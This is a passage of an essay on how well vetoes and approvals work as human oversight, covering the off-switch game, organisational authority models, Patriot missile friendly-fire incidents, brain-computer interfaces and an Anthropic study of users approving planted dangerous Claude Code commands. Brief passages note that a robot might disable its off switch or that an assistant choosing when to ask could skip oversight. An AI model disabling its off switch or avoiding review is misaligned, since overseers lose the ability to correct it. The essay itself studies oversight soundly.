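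In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if a plan was refused. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, so every group scored less than it would have under the plan the second had asked for.

Each of the 60 games had two versions, for a total of 120 proposals. The requesting group would have lost points under 83 of them, and its representative vetoed every one, so the veto prevented every loss. The other 37 would have helped all three groups, and all of them passed. But in all 60 games the representative had asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, and most of the time no such plan reached a vote.

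In one version of each game, the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit. This raised the number of agreements that helped everyone from 6 in 60 games to 31.

These vetoes were unusually easy to use well, because each voter saw exactly what its group would gain or lose. The proposers also did worse than Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts. In the game above, a fourth plan would have yielded 57, 47 and 50, which was better for the proposer than a refusal and acceptable to the others. A veto holder therefore depends on the proposer's competence as well as goodwill.

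Conscious will, as Libet described it, has the same limitation, as with the woman who feels no urge to call an ambulance for her neighbour. But the brain is not bargaining, so there is no reason to expect the urges it produces to be only just good enough to accept.

### The average value of a veto

When the proposer has no opposing aims, the main use of a veto is to catch mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this case to find when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Because the robot waits, the person strictly has a power of approval rather than a veto, but an attentive person with a veto would get the same results.

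Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for switching off. The designers have built the robot to maximise *U*, but it is uncertain what *U* is. If it decides alone, the best it can do is to act when *U* is positive on average and otherwise switch itself off, which gives max(E[*U*], 0), where E stands for the average. If the person knows *U* and stops the action whenever *U* is negative, the average result is E[max(*U*, 0)]. And

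E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side cannot be smaller, because the person chooses the better outcome in each case, while the robot has to make one choice for all of them. The left side is larger whenever *U* could be either positive or negative, so a robot of this kind has a reason to leave its off switch working.

This result assumes that the person knows whether the action is good and chooses accordingly, without any drawback to consulting them, and that the robot has no aims of its own. The person must also be the robot's only source of information about *U*. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the robot might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide.

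Suppose 70 per cent of a system's proposed actions are worth +10 to the person and 30 per cent are worth −20.

| What the person does | Calculation | Average value per action |
|---|---|---|
| Lets everything through | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | +1 |
| Cancels every bad action and no good ones | 0.7 × 10 | +7 |
| Cancels only half the bad actions | 0.7 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 | +4 |
| Also cancels a tenth of the good actions | 0.63 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 | +3.3 |
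| Cancels half of all actions at random | 0.35 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 | +0.5 |

In general, if the person cancels a share *h* of the bad actions and a share *f* of the good ones, the veto adds 6*h* − 7*f* to the average. Someone who cannot tell good actions from bad ones cancels both equally often, so *h* = *f* and the veto lowers the average by *h*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that a robot gains nothing by keeping an off switch that is triggered at random, regardless of what the action is worth.

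They also work out what happens when people make mistakes, mostly in cases where little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from waiting is

Δ = *σ*²E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*|Pr(*C*).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, *π*′ is how steeply this probability rises with *U*, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices depend closely on the action's value. The second term is the value that would be lost if the person's interventions were random. For a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, the second term is larger because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off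 switch.

A veto can also lose its value as the proposed actions improve. If 99 per cent of actions are worth +10 and 1 per cent are worth −20, the average is 9.7 without a veto and 9.9 with a perfect one. A person who vetoes every bad action but also more than about 2 per cent of the good ones would do better without a veto. But rare mistakes can still justify a veto if they are serious enough. If each bad action is worth −2,000, the average is −10.1 without a veto and 9.9 with a perfect one.

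Checking takes time as well. In the original example, a perfect veto adds 6 per action, so it is not worth using if the time spent checking an action is worth more than that. A person with time to check only a quarter of the actions, picked at random, raises the average from 1 to just 2.5. They would do better if they could tell in advance which actions were risky, but that also requires information.

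### What the veto holder does not know

The person in the original off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an AI assistant has code that would delete a person's unwanted files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

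| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a person with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 and refuses. This avoids the crash worth −5 but also loses the +3. A person with version 2.0 expects an average of +2 and agrees. The average over all four cases is +1.

The person and the assistant do better, averaging +1.75, if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. The person then decides on fewer actions, but they know the code is new whenever they are asked, so they can answer correctly. If the person could see the code's version themselves, the average would be +2.

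Garber and colleagues also prove that if the person has no useful information that the assistant lacks, the assistant loses nothing by never asking. Both results assume that the assistant has exactly the same goals as the person. If its goals might differ, letting it decide when to ask would remove the protection in the cases where the person most needs it.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, consider a proposer whose aims differ from the decision-maker's. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one to his boss. If the boss has also learned what the projects are worth, she chooses her own favourite. If she has not, she accepts his recommendation, because it will probably suit her reasonably well and choosing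 blindly could be disastrous. In that case he has real authority, even though she keeps the formal right to decide.

Let *p* be the probability that the boss is informed, *q* the probability that the subordinate is, *B* the value to her of her favourite project, and *α* the share of that value she can expect from his favourite. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she gets on average

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB*.

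With *B* = 100, *α* = 0.6, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, this is 20 + 43.2 = 63.2.

This boss has more than a veto, because she can carry out a project of her own. In the simplest version of the model, the subordinate's favourite is worth either *B* or nothing to her. If she could only refuse, turning down a worthless project would leave her with nothing, so she would get 0.9 × 60 = 54 however well informed she was, unless the threat of refusal changed what the subordinate recommended. The other 9.2 she gets comes from being able to choose a project herself.

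The boss's benefit from becoming informed is (1 − *αq*)*B*. If *α* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, this is 70, but if both are 0.9, it is only 19. She therefore has less reason to check a subordinate who is more capable and whose aims are closer to hers. This is sensible, but it makes any bad proposal more likely to get through. Aghion and Tirole also find that bosses check less when they supervise many people or have to decide quickly.

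Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply the model to people who work with AI. The more reliable the AI is, the less effort a worker makes to find the best choice, even when the worker has the final say. They conclude that an organisation may sometimes do better with a less reliable AI. This conclusion follows from the incentives they assume, and experiments are needed to measure how well people catch a machine's mistakes.

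A veto holder who knows little can sometimes demand proof before accepting a proposal. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one project would harm the boss and her subordinate can prove which one it is. She can refuse every proposal until he shows her that his is safe. A homeowner who knows nothing about wiring can likewise refuse to let an electrician start without seeing a certificate. This works only if the veto holder can check the proof and tolerate the delay. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets similar conditions for AI recommendations: approving them gives a person little control unless that person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the system in practice.

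Aghion and Tirole also discuss a subordinate who needs no prior approval but whom the boss can stop later at a loss. The boss will stop him only when she would lose more by letting him continue. In the example with 70 per cent good actions, suppose stopping an action under way brings a loss of 5. Even a perfect veto then gives an average of 7 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, compared with 7 if the person could have refused the bad actions before they began.

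### When the proposer expects a veto

A veto can change what people propose as well as cancel actions, but this does not always help the veto holder. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a boss who keeps a veto over a better-informed subordinate usually does worse than one who gives it up, unless their interests conflict very strongly.

Suppose a department needs between £0 and £100,000, only the department knows how much, and it always wants £10,000 more than it needs. Its manager wants to fund it as close to its need as possible, but she can only approve or refuse its request, and refusal leaves it with £0. If it asks for £15,000, she can work out that it needs £5,000. She refuses, because £0 is closer to £5,000 than £15,000 is. A department that expects this will ask for more, so that it looks like a department with greater needs, and the veto therefore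 makes requests less informative.

The manager's control also depends on what happens after a refusal. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, shows that she can do much better if she can choose this outcome in advance. Her best choice in this example is to give the department £90,000 after a refusal. The department then gains nothing by asking for more than £90,000, and she has no reason to refuse a smaller request. The department still gets £10,000 too much most of the time, but no longer when its needs are greatest. Most of the manager's control comes from setting the outcome of a refusal, which someone with only a veto cannot do.

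*Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes Dessein's conclusion. In its model, a subordinate may drop a poor project because he expects a refusal. If poor projects are common enough and a veto deters them, keeping the veto is better than giving it up, however much the veto holder and the subordinate disagree. A veto can therefore be valuable even if its holder never uses it.

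The British Parliament has a veto of this kind over most of the detailed regulations that ministers make. Under the negative procedure, a regulation becomes law without a vote, but either House can cancel it within a set period, usually 40 days. According to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, the House of Commons last cancelled one in 1979. Vetoes may be rare because ministers avoid making regulations that Parliament would reject, or because members seldom look closely enough to object. Parliament debates these regulations only if a member asks, and a backbencher's request is unlikely to succeed without wide support. Since either explanation is possible, we can't infer from the small number of vetoes how much control Parliament has.

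## People who can only cancel what a machine starts

The British Parliament usually has 40 days to cancel a regulation, but people who supervise a machine may have a minute or less to stop an action the machine has started, often after hours without a problem.

### Approval and veto on a scale of automation

Engineers have distinguished approval from veto for decades. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. These range from level 1, where the person makes every decision, to level 10, where the computer selects and carries out the action and determines whether the person is told. Approval and veto are adjacent levels in the middle of the scale.

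| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Selects an action | Carry it out or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person agrees | Approve |
| 6 | Selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | Veto |
| 7 | Carries out the action and then informs the person | Neither |

At level 6, the person originally had "plenty of time" to stop the computer. In the version researchers now usually cite, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the person has only a "restricted time to veto". Even if the machine is the same, the person's chances of stopping it are very different.

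The scale ranks systems by how much the computer does, which is a poor guide to how much the person controls. Someone at level 5 who approves everything has no more influence than someone at level 7. A machine can also operate at different levels for different parts of a job. It might identify a target on its own and then wait for a person's permission to fire, but the person's decision will depend heavily on the identification.

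### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, operators can abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

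The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle every step. Hawley believes the mode's apparent success made the Army trust it too much.

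On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing the pilot and the navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. They checked for the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft send automatically and found none. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

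The crew's information was wrong or incomplete in several ways. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fit them. The aircraft's identification system had a fault the airmen did not know about, most likely a loss of power. The aircraft might still have answered a query in a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to use a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

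If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without focusing on how to recognise false alarms. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures.

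By the ministry's account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so they had the power to approve a launch. In the second incident, the human role was closer to a veto. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

In one failure Hawley describes, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the Patriot missile's seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

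The standby arrangement had turned the veto into an approval, and the tactical director gave that approval without realising it. The operators could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight. He doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an F-18.

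A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a period with about 41,000 coalition flights. When real targets are so rare among friendly aircraft, a noticeable share of even a very accurate system's alarms will be false. If the system mistakes one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it will make about two such mistakes in 41,000 flights. If it also detects all nine missiles, two of its eleven alarms will be false. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the same totals for US Patriot units, which made eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Operators who trusted the system were therefore right most of the time, which made its mistakes harder to catch.

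These totals include only the occasions when a Patriot fired. They leave out any cases where crews doubted an alarm and rightly held back, just as Libet's computer stored no EEG for the urges his students suppressed. We therefore can't tell from the Patriot record how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

Having little to do helps to explain why operators miss the machine's mistakes. A US general described their job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People in that position lose track of the situation, so they have to spend that minute working out what is happening before they can judge whether to step in. Hawley adds that earlier tests had shown that the system tended to misidentify objects, but the crews' training did not cover this. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

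After the second incident, the US Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only when it specifically authorised them. This gave people real power to approve shots, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to use it. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against many missiles at once, when operators could be overwhelmed if they tried to approve each shot. The choice between approval and veto therefore depends on how much harm a delay would do and how often the machine is wrong.

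### Devices that act on brain signals

A brain-computer interface, which controls a device through a person's brain activity, may act on the person's preparation to move. Blankertz and colleagues warn that it may then act on a premature intention, before the person's last chance to veto it. People can often stop their own arm even after it has started moving, but a robotic hand that responds to the first signs of preparation may close before they can stop it.

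After their braking study in a driving simulator, the group repeated the experiment with 20 people in a real car on a test track and found the same pattern of brain activity before emergency braking. The researchers mention that a car detecting this pattern could tighten the seat belts instead of braking immediately. If the driver then decides to swerve, a tight belt does little harm, while early braking might. One way to preserve the driver's veto is therefore to limit the device to actions that are easy to undo until the driver's decision is clearer.

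People who are paralysed need some other way to stop a device. In 2016, Surjo Soekadar and colleagues tested a motorised hand exoskeleton with six people who had lost the use of their hands through spinal cord injuries. The exoskeleton closed the hand when EEG showed that the wearer was trying to grasp something. The wearer could open the hand with a sideways eye movement, and so cancel a grasp the device had started by mistake. In 2017, Jens Clausen and colleagues recommended building some form of veto into any semi-autonomous neuroprosthesis, a device that uses signals from the nervous system to replace a lost function.

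The advantage of using the eyes is that the veto still works when the device misreads the brain signals. A veto sent through the same EEG signals would be least reliable when the device was misreading them. Still, the wearer has to notice the mistake and move their eyes in time, and if the hand has closed on a hot cup, the wearer may already be burned.

In some newer interfaces, an AI helps carry out the movement. In 2025, Johannes Lee and colleagues added AI "copilots" to an EEG interface for moving a cursor or a robotic arm. With a copilot, a paralysed participant hit cursor targets at 3.9 times the previous rate and could use the arm to move blocks to chosen places, which was impossible without the AI's help. The participant had more than a veto, because the movements still depended on their brain signals. But the result shows that people can gain control over an outcome by giving up some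 control over the steps towards it.

### Stopping an AI agent

AI agents make it easier to measure how people use a veto, because software can record every decision. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve nearly all its requests for permission to act but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. The difference does not prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single routine command. The high approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands are safe or that people have stopped reading them.

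Anthropic tested this by having an outside company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if they approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

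Anthropic's automated checking program blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The published totals also show how often the testers and the program agreed.

| | Program blocked the command | Program allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the program had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, 6 more than the program alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the program blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. The commands that the program missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise, so adding a person would catch fewer of them than you might expect from the 13.6 per cent.

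Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent suggests that people pay less attention after repeated requests, although people who get through more requests may also work less carefully to begin with.

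Evidence from real use suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and they may have been doing different kinds of work.

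Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives "approval fatigue" as the reason users switch off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. With the automated check, users can still approve actions, because the agent may ask them for permission when the check blocks one. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

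The experiment with the testers measured approval, and people with only a veto might do better or worse. A permission request at least draws attention to each command, whereas someone with a veto has to notice the danger unprompted. But someone spared dozens of routine requests may have more attention left for the few actions that matter.

The available figures on interruptions do not show how well people use a veto. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners, although they do so at nearly twice the rate. More importantly, an interruption is not necessarily a caught mistake. Some users stop the agent to add a detail they forgot, and others stop it when it was about to do the right thing. To measure how well people use a veto, researchers would have to plant dangerous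 actions in the agent's work and count how many people stop them in time.

### How automation affects the sense of agency

People who supervise a machine may also feel less responsible for what it does. Researchers can ask them to rate their sense of agency, but they may report what they think they should feel. Many studies therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to perceive the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier, so the interval seems shorter.

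Patrick Haggard and colleagues introduced the measure in 2002, using a clock like Libet's and playing a tone 250 ms after each key press. Compared with their judgements of a press or a tone on its own, people placed the press 15 ms later and the tone 46 ms earlier. The perceived interval was therefore

250 − 15 − 46 = 189 ms.

When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch involuntarily, the twitch and the tone instead seemed further apart than they were.

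Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used intentional binding to study people supervising an aircraft in a simulator. When another plane came into conflict with theirs, participants had to choose a new heading, set it and press a button to engage it. They then learned whether they had avoided the conflict, and estimated the time between the button press and this feedback. Across four levels of automation, the computer took over progressively more of the procedure. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* explains that participants' estimates grew steadily longer as automation increased, which means binding weakened. Berberian and colleagues also found that binding strength was related to how much agency people said they had.

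Automation may reduce people's sense of agency partly because it leaves them with less to choose. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which the sense of agency was strongest when people had the most options and weakest when they had only one. In another, people felt less agency when someone ordered them to act than when they chose freely. The people who gave the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. Their position may be closer to that of someone who sets an AI agent a task and watches it work, although ordering a person also shifts some of the moral responsibility.

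None of this research tested a veto, which lets people affect an outcome either by doing nothing and letting the machine act, or by stopping it. Psychologists have studied something like each of these separately.

In three experiments reported in *Something from nothing*, Weller, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) found that people can have a vivid sense of agency for events that follow from their deliberate choice not to act. Pfister (2021) notes that deliberately not acting can also produce binding, compared with a situation that looks and sounds the same but involves different intentions. So a supervisor who considers an action and lets it go ahead may well feel that the result is partly their own doing. But this depends on having made a choice, which a supervisor who was looking at something else has not done.

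Cancelling seems to work differently. In *To prevent means to know*, Pfister, Tonn and colleagues (2021) found that people who prevented an event reported a sense of agency but did not show it on indirect measures. This may be because successful prevention leaves nothing to perceive. If a supervisor stops an agent from deleting a folder, the folder is still there. This can't be the whole explanation, because an action can show binding without a perceivable effect if the person expects one. But someone who presses a stop button expects nothing to happen, which may not be enough to produce binding.

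How to interpret these findings depends on what binding measures. Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*, point out that intervals also seem shorter when people merely watch one event cause another. They suggest that binding may reflect a belief that two events are causally connected, and that acting voluntarily strengthens this belief. If they are right, the autopilot experiment shows that people saw a weaker connection between the button press and the outcome as automation increased. That judgement might be correct, since the computer was doing more of the work. The experiment would not show that people had lost a feeling of agency separate from such beliefs.

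### Feeling in control and being in control

A person can feel in control without being in control. The tactical director's order to ready the launchers was the decision to fire, though it seemed to leave that decision for later. A programmer who has approved 50 commands in a row may feel in charge of the agent, but after that many approvals, testers approved about 19 out of every 20 dangerous commands. People can also have control without feeling it. A train passenger within reach of the emergency brake may not feel involved in driving the train, but could stop it at once if someone fell onto the track.

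A person's control over a machine they can only veto depends on whether the machine stops when they tell it to, and whether they would tell it to stop if something was wrong. Engineers can test the first by pressing the stop button, and the second by planting errors and checking whether the person stops the machine. Measures of intentional binding and ratings of agency can't replace these tests.

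The sense of agency might still matter if people who lack it become worse at stepping in. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes a proposal that a weak sense of agency is one cause of operators' failure to take over when automated equipment breaks down. It mentions the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as cases where operators may have been unable to retake control. But people who take little part in a task also know less about what the machine is doing, which could explain both their weak sense of agency and their failure to take over. If so, an interface that only made people feel more involved would not make them better at taking over, and could make them overconfident.

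After 2003, the US Army focused its changes on crews' abilities. Instructors added incidents like the two shootings to the training and taught crews to question the system's identifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when operators faced a situation they had not trained for.

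## Whether cancelling an AI's actions is enough for agency

Planted errors can show whether people stop a machine in time, but not whether the machine's actions are in any sense their own. Suppose an AI agent orders stock for a small chain shop. Head office set the agent's goals, and the shop's manager can't place or change orders. Each order appears on her screen for one minute and then goes to the supplier unless she cancels it. One morning she reads an order for 40 kettles and doesn't cancel it. Does that mean she ordered the kettles?

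When the manager presses "cancel", cancelling is clearly something she does. It is less clear how she stands to the orders she lets through.

### The argument by analogy

Libet's picture of the mind suggests an argument that she is an agent with respect to these orders too:

1. In ordinary voluntary action, the unconscious brain starts the action and consciousness can only cancel it.
2. People are agents with respect to these actions all the same.
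3. Someone who can only cancel an AI system's actions stands in the same relation to them.
4. So that person is an agent with respect to the AI system's actions.

Recent writers have discussed Libet's work and AI together without making this argument. Ikrar and Sophian (2026), in *NeuroPhilosophy and Free Will*, review free won't, brain-computer interfaces and AI, and suggest that agency comes in degrees. They do not ask whether Libet's veto resembles a veto over a machine. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* takes from Libet the idea that autonomy may have less to do with starting an action than with the story people tell about it afterwards.

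The argument has a gap because its first premise is about consciousness, while its second is about the whole person, including the brain that started the movement. Together, the premises show that people can be agents even if their consciousness only cancels actions. The conclusion about AI needs the stronger claim that cancelling actions is what makes people agents, which the premises do not show. Similarly, a football team can score goals even if its goalkeeper only stops shots, but the team does not score by stopping shots.

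### Does the brain start actions on its own?

The evidence for the first premise is weaker than it was in Libet's day. On the accumulator account, the brain commits to a movement only just before it happens. The students in Libet's experiment had also consciously agreed to flex before they felt any urge to do so.

A defender of the analogy could fall back on a more modest premise, that people often act without consciously starting the action. This is hard to deny of Mele's driver, who flips the turn indicator without thinking. But a driver can also consciously decide to signal, which is more than a veto, so the driver resembles the shop manager less.

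If the first premise is false, the argument doesn't support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Someone might say that a bridge is safe because an engineer inspected it yesterday, when the engineer was at home ill. The supposed inspection then gives us no reason to trust the bridge, but the bridge may still be safe. Similarly, the manager might be an agent with respect to the orders for reasons unrelated to when brain activity begins.

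### Does the veto make people agents?

Almost everyone accepts that people are agents with respect to their ordinary actions. The harder question is whether the power to cancel explains this.

*On Being Someone* contrasts things people do, such as walking across a room or winking, with things their bodies do, such as regulating blood flow or blinking. However, people can hold back a blink for a while, as Kornhuber and Deecke's students did when they stared at a fixed point. People can also hold their breath, but few of us would count each of the roughly 20,000 breaths we take in a day as an action. So being able to cancel something our bodies do is not enough to make it something we do.

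People can also act without a veto. A tennis player cannot stop her racket in the last instant before it meets the ball, but she still hits the ball. One could reply that the stroke is hers because she could have stopped a moment earlier. But suppose that, unknown to her, a fault in her brain had removed her ability to stop for the whole second of the swing and affected nothing else. She wanted to hit the ball and never thought of stopping, so it would be strange to say that she did not hit it.

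A better explanation is that the brain's initiatives already belong to the person. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) cites a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues that a movement is an action only if some norm or value of the person drives it. A spasm caused by Parkinson's disease is not an action, because nothing the person values drives it. Flipping a car's indicator is an action even if the driver is thinking about lunch, because a concern for safety or a respect for the rules drives it. This distinguishes the two movements without relying on a veto.

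The philosopher Neil Levy gives consciousness a larger role, arguing that only actions with consciousness in their causal history fully express the person. The National Humanities Center's *Control* (2010) disputes the related "Frail Control hypothesis", its name for the view that people have little control over their behaviour because nonconscious influences are everywhere. Its reply to Levy, in an exchange also from the National Humanities Center (2010), argues that it is unclear how anyone could test his claim, and that there is little reason to think control is always better when conscious processes take part.

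On Levy's view, the veto would still have some importance, because people who are aware of an intention can consider doing otherwise, as Gomes pointed out. But the result would belong to the person because their own values determined it, whether they cancelled the movement or completed it. Velmans, too, regards the unconscious processes behind a choice as part of the person.

So the second premise is true, but for a reason that does not support the analogy. The woman on the sofa reached for her phone because of her own habits and curiosity, which had nothing to do with her ability to stop. The shop manager can also stop the order for kettles, but it did not come from her.

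### How a brain differs from an AI system

The third premise is that the two relations are the same. They differ in at least four ways, not all of which count against the manager.

| | A person's own movement | An AI action the person can only cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The person's habits, wants and plans | Training and instructions from other people |
| Access to reasons | The reasons are the person's own, even if they misjudge them | Only what the system displays |
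| Time to cancel | A fraction of a second | As long as the designers allow |
| Earlier goal-setting | The person has often set the goal | None |

The difference in origin would be larger if the AI system were itself an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that free will in AI is less far-fetched than people might expect, because we can apply decision theory to AI systems and view them as agents that make choices. It sets out criteria for free will and leaves open whether any current system meets them. If the ordering system did meet them, the order would be the system's own action, and the manager would be supervising it. Agents who act together usually share a plan, and she has no part in the system's plan.

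If the system is not an agent, it doesn't follow that the order is hers. A man who could have diverted a flood but didn't has not flooded the valley, though he may bear much of the blame for the damage.

The difference in access to reasons is larger than it may look, given how often people misjudge why they act. The woman on the sofa can act for a reason without identifying it, because it is already hers. If the ordering system chose kettles because it predicted a cold month, that reason can become the manager's only if she learns of it and agrees. If the screen shows only "40 kettles", she can agree with the number but not with the reason for it.

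The manager has a minute, which is 600 times as long as the 100 milliseconds Libet allowed for a veto. She can read the order twice, look in the stockroom and phone a colleague. Letting an order go ahead can therefore be a considered decision, which most of Libet's students could not have made in the last moment before a flex.

But the students had at least agreed to flex, whereas the manager never agreed to buy kettles, or even to sell them in the shop.

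### An AI system that its user instructs

Real AI agents usually take instructions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a user in the "consultant" role, who gives preferences and can request changes to the agent's work, and an "approver", who can specify in advance when the agent must ask. Suppose the shop manager could tell the system to keep two weeks' supply of kettles and spend no more than £500. An order that followed from these instructions would originate partly with her, and she would know at least one of the reasons for it.

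Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, describe a brain-controlled wheelchair whose user has four basic commands: forward, stop, left and right. The chair avoids obstacles by itself. The user may not mind which path it takes across the room, and may be glad not to steer from moment to moment. Maslen and Rainey argue that for devices that move things, choosing the goal is the most important part of control. On this view, a woman who directs the chair to the window has gone to the window, although the chair did much of the steering.

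This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people who use AI agents cannot be agents themselves. But the analogy still fails, because a person who sets the goal has more than a veto. Giving one instruction does not guarantee that she will keep that control, however. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that a user's final choice about whether to use an AI system's output does not by itself establish control over the action the system carries out. Its criterion is whether users can revise an earlier direction and keep authority over how the system carries it out. If a manager stopped selling kettles in March but cannot withdraw her January instruction, she can again only cancel the AI's actions.

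The reply also works less well when the way something is done matters as much as the result. Maslen and Rainey mainly discuss implants that turn imagined speech into sound, with a language model filling in and correcting the words. People often start to speak with only "hazy intentions", such as wanting to agree with someone, before they have chosen the words. If someone sets only the goal of agreeing and then doesn't interrupt the implant, they haven't said the particular words it produces in the usual sense.

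A veto is still useful here. According to *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, the power to retract would help distinguish what a user discloses deliberately from what the device discloses by mistake, although listeners might still take a mistake as the user's own words. But a user's failure to retract a sentence is weak evidence that they meant it, particularly if the device has already said it aloud. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* describes proposals for a "go" signal, so that the user would approve speech before the device produces it rather than veto it.

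Maslen and Rainey also distinguish producing words from owning them. They say people own an utterance if they endorse its content as representing them. If a widower endorsed every line of a letter that an AI system wrote to his late wife's friends, the letter would be his in one important way, even though he did not compose it.

An AI system could also learn from its user without instructions. Suppose it had studied ten years of the manager's orders and now placed the same orders she would have. She would be less likely to cancel them, but they still would not be her acts. Similarly, if my brother knows my tastes and orders my usual lunch before I arrive, ordering it was his act, even if I would have chosen the same thing.

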